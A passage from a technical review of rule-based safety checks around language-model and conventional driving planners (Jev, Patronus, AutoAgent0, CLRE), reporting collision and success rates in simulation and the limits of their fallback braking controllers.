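| What Jev received | Collisions in the merge | Collisions in replayed traffic |
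|---|---|---|
| Scene description | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Consequences, assuming constant speed | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Consequences, learned prediction | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Consequences, copied from the simulator | 2.0% | 0% |

Calculating the consequences produced nearly all of the reduction, even with the crude assumption that other vehicles keep their speed and heading. Compared with that assumption, the learned prediction led to two fewer collisions in the merge and five more in replayed traffic, differences that could easily be due to chance.

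Learned prediction helped the car stop more promptly than constant-speed prediction. Constant-speed prediction assumes that the vehicle behind will not brake, which often makes slowing down appear dangerous. When passengers in replayed traffic asked the car to stop, the car took 3.4 seconds with constant-speed prediction and 1.8 seconds with learned prediction.

General caution does not explain the result in the merge. When the passenger made no request, the car averaged 19.2 metres per second with learned predictions and 20.1 without them. When the passenger asked it to hurry, it was slightly faster with the predictions. In replayed traffic, however, adding the predictions slowed the hurried car from 11.2 to 8.5 metres per second, so caution may have contributed there.

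Step-by-step reasoning does not explain it either, because Jev writes none. An agent that used the small model GPT-4o-mini to reason in words over the scene description collided in 33.7% of drives on 30 of the 50 merge scenes. When given the predicted consequences instead, the same model collided in 2.2% of drives across all 50 scenes. The two setups also differed in their instructions, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

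A reasoning model, GPT-6-luna, collided in 0.6% of drives when it received the consequences, which is three collisions compared with Jev's 12. Reasoning may therefore help, but the comparison is uncertain because nine of Jev's collisions came from three scenes. GPT-6-luna also took 2.2 seconds per decision, and the simulator paused while the model decided.

These results suggest that a simple physical calculation, rather than slow reasoning, can greatly reduce collisions. AsyncDriver's results fit this explanation, since its collision score improved only when a rule-based path scorer was added to the language model's guidance. Another useful test would be to replace Jev with a rule that picks any action without a predicted collision, which would show how much the language model contributes to safety, as opposed to understanding the passenger's requests.

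Jev can ignore the warnings, but it followed the instruction in 98.7% of the merge decisions in which a safe action existed. A strict block would have changed only one of the 12 choices that led to a collision. In eight of the collisions, a car was trapped near the end of the ramp after every action had looked dangerous for several steps. By then, the car could probably no longer avoid a collision. Predicting two seconds ahead may not be enough in such cases, because a car travelling at 19 metres per second needs 2.7 seconds to stop, even when braking firmly.

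The simulator also supplied exact positions and speeds. LeapAD's own scene descriptions leave out the speeds of other vehicles, so it could not make even the constant-speed prediction from them. LeapVAD's descriptions include speed, which makes the prediction possible, but they miss about half of the critical objects.

### Choosing from a menu of checked paths

A stricter design lets the slow model choose only among actions that have passed a check. Pal (2026), in *Patronus*, combines Alpamayo 1.5 with a conventional planner in CARLA. Alpamayo 1.5 takes about 11 seconds per answer on a consumer graphics card, so it runs in the background while the planner works 20 times per simulated second:

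1. The planner proposes up to six options: keep the lane, nudge left or right, change lanes to the left or right, or make an emergency stop.
2. Software blocks any path that passes too close to an obstacle. The required margin grows with speed and is 0.82 metres at the cruising speed of 8.3 metres per second.
3. Alpamayo 1.5 chooses among the remaining options. If its answer does not match one of them, the car takes the default, normally keeping its lane.
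4. A veto covers requests outside the menu, such as emergency acceleration. These take effect only if the planner's own calculations support them.
5. A final rule applies full braking if a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, or if an obstacle or pedestrian is too close. No other component can override it.

Like a Simplex backup, the braking rule has final authority, but it has no proof of safety. Its thresholds are fixed engineering estimates, which Pal plans to replace with values that depend on speed.

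Pal examined 36 drives, about 33 minutes of simulated time, and found that the veto never fired. The software converted requests to brake or swerve into menu options before the veto could examine them. Only requests for emergency acceleration could reach the veto, and the model made none, so the result does not show that the model's requests were safe.

The car used the default lane-keeping path in 91% of control steps. Keeping the lane is often the right choice, but the software also discarded some of the model's advice. It accepted only exact keywords, so it did not recognise "nudge to the right" as a choice. It also cut long prompts from the end, where the menu was, and an error in the road-width check ruled out almost all lane changes.

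When the car was stuck, the system requested an escape plan from Alpamayo 1.5. It made eight requests, and the car carried out a plan in only three cases. The car spent 23% of all control steps waiting for a plan, an average of almost a minute per request. The software could lose a request before the model processed it, and the wait had no time limit. Including ordinary stops, the car was stationary 49% of the time.

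Four of the 36 drives included a collision, even though the planner received the true positions of all road users within 60 metres, including pedestrians hidden behind parked trucks. One weakness of the path check is that it uses only the current positions of obstacles, whereas even Jev's simplest predictor projects their movement. It is uncertain whether this caused any of the collisions.

Patronus has no benchmark scores yet, and the audit does not compare it with the same planner running alone, so the audit cannot show whether Alpamayo 1.5 makes the car safer. The audit does show that a sensible safety design can fail in the software that connects its parts, and that the number of vetoes is a poor measure of whether a safety check works.

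### Braking or driving around a blockage

*AutoAgent0* (2026) compares a system that only brakes with one that also looks for a way around. The second system checks paths from an existing planner, SparseDriveV2, and asks a VLM for a recovery manoeuvre only if it rejects them all. The VLM can choose from 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle. Software then turns the chosen manoeuvre into a path and checks it before the car follows it.

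The check adapts the PDM score. A predicted collision within a short period sets the score to 0, and the system rejects paths that score below 0.43. The check is a useful filter, but it does not guarantee safety, because a path with a dangerously short time to collision with another vehicle can still score up to 0.58 and pass if it makes good progress and stays in its lane. A short time to collision with a pedestrian always leads to rejection.

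The researchers added the components one at a time on Fail2Drive, a set of CARLA routes that includes unfamiliar hazards.

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With path checks and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with exact object positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

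The path checks alone removed almost four fifths of the collisions, but they slightly lowered the success rate because a car that brakes and never continues still fails its route. Adding recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate by more than nine percentage points but nearly tripled the number of collisions, from about 10 to 29 over 200 routes. The full system was still much safer than the planner alone.

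Recovery with the VLM led to 0.125 collisions per route, compared with 0.210 when manoeuvres were chosen at random. Telling the VLM why earlier attempts had been rejected raised success from 77.3% to 83.4% with the same number of attempts, but collisions also rose slightly, to 0.145 per route. Slow reasoning therefore mainly helped get the car moving again, and the rule-based check prevented most of the collisions.

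The simulator paused during each request to the VLM, which took about 4.2 seconds. A car already stopped at a blockage can usually wait that long, but a moving car would need separate protection. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results do not demonstrate safety during a real delay of this length.

### A check around a planner without a language model

Checks can also reduce collisions in systems without a language model. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a system called CLRE to VAD without retraining it. CLRE creates several variations of VAD's path, such as braking or moving sideways. It discards any that would bring the car within five centimetres of where VAD predicts other road users will be over the next three seconds. From the rest, it picks the path that best balances progress, distance from others and similarity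 to VAD's plan.

A forward radar also limits the car's speed when it detects an approaching obstacle. The highest speed *v* that CLRE allows satisfies

*v* × *T* + *v*² / (2*a*) = *d* − 2

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres, *T* is a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and *a* is a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. The formula leaves a margin of two metres. With an obstacle 20 metres ahead, the limit is 10.5 metres per second, or about 38 km/h. This limit does not depend on VAD recognising the obstacle.

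On all 220 Bench2Drive routes, CLRE cut collisions from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. The total fell from 117 to 97, even though the car drove about a fifth farther. If the collisions were independent, the fall in the rate would be about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that path checks can reduce collisions without slow reasoning, though the base planner, VAD, was weak. Even with CLRE, the car had a collision about every 180 metres.

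Hu and colleagues tested CLRE on 36 routes with individual parts removed. Without the path check, collisions rose from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance. Without the radar limit and the improved braking, they rose to 16. These numbers are small, but both changes are in the expected direction. Without the reward for progress, collisions fell to two, but the car completed 15 routes instead of 22.

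CLRE's backup is also much weaker than a Simplex safe controller. If every path fails the check, the car follows the centre of its route at its current speed, unless the radar rule slows it down. CLRE does not check this backup path against predicted traffic. The system is currently too slow for real use, because VAD and CLRE's planning together take about 232 milliseconds per step and the simulator needs a command every 50 milliseconds.

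### Missed objects and stopped cars

A check based on wrong information can approve a dangerous path. When LeapAD hit a car that the VLM had not reported, a check using the same scene description would have found nothing wrong. The check needs an independent source of information about the road, such as CLRE's radar or the separate object detector in *AutoAgent0*. That detector still makes mistakes. Replacing its output with exact information from the simulator raised the full system's success rate by seven percentage points and reduced its collisions by about a quarter.

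Wrong predictions cause similar problems. CLRE normally checks a path against only the most likely movement of each road user, so it may approve a path that is dangerous if a pedestrian does something less likely. When Hu and colleagues checked paths against every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments with no acceptable path rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. They went back to using only the most likely movement, which keeps the car moving but leaves some possible collisions unchecked.

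Many simpler monitors are too quick to stop the car. *AutoAgent0* also reports tests of SparseDriveV2 with other safety systems. The planner alone succeeded on 63.8% of these routes. Success fell to 55.6% with a rule that brakes when distances are too short to be safe, and to 48.8% with a controller that adjusts speed to avoid predicted collisions. In one example, the speed controller stopped the car for a blockage and kept it there until time ran out.

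A monitor based on the planner's uncertainty did even worse, with a success rate of 46.3%. In one test, its warning was too brief to trigger braking, and the car hit a pedestrian. The monitor has the same weakness as an uncertainty-based gate.

Stopping is usually much safer than a collision, but it is not always safe. Waiting behind roadworks on a quiet street causes little danger, while a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. A safe controller for real roads would therefore need to choose where to stop as well as when to brake. Patronus, AutoAgent0 and CLRE do not yet have a backup that can provably do this.
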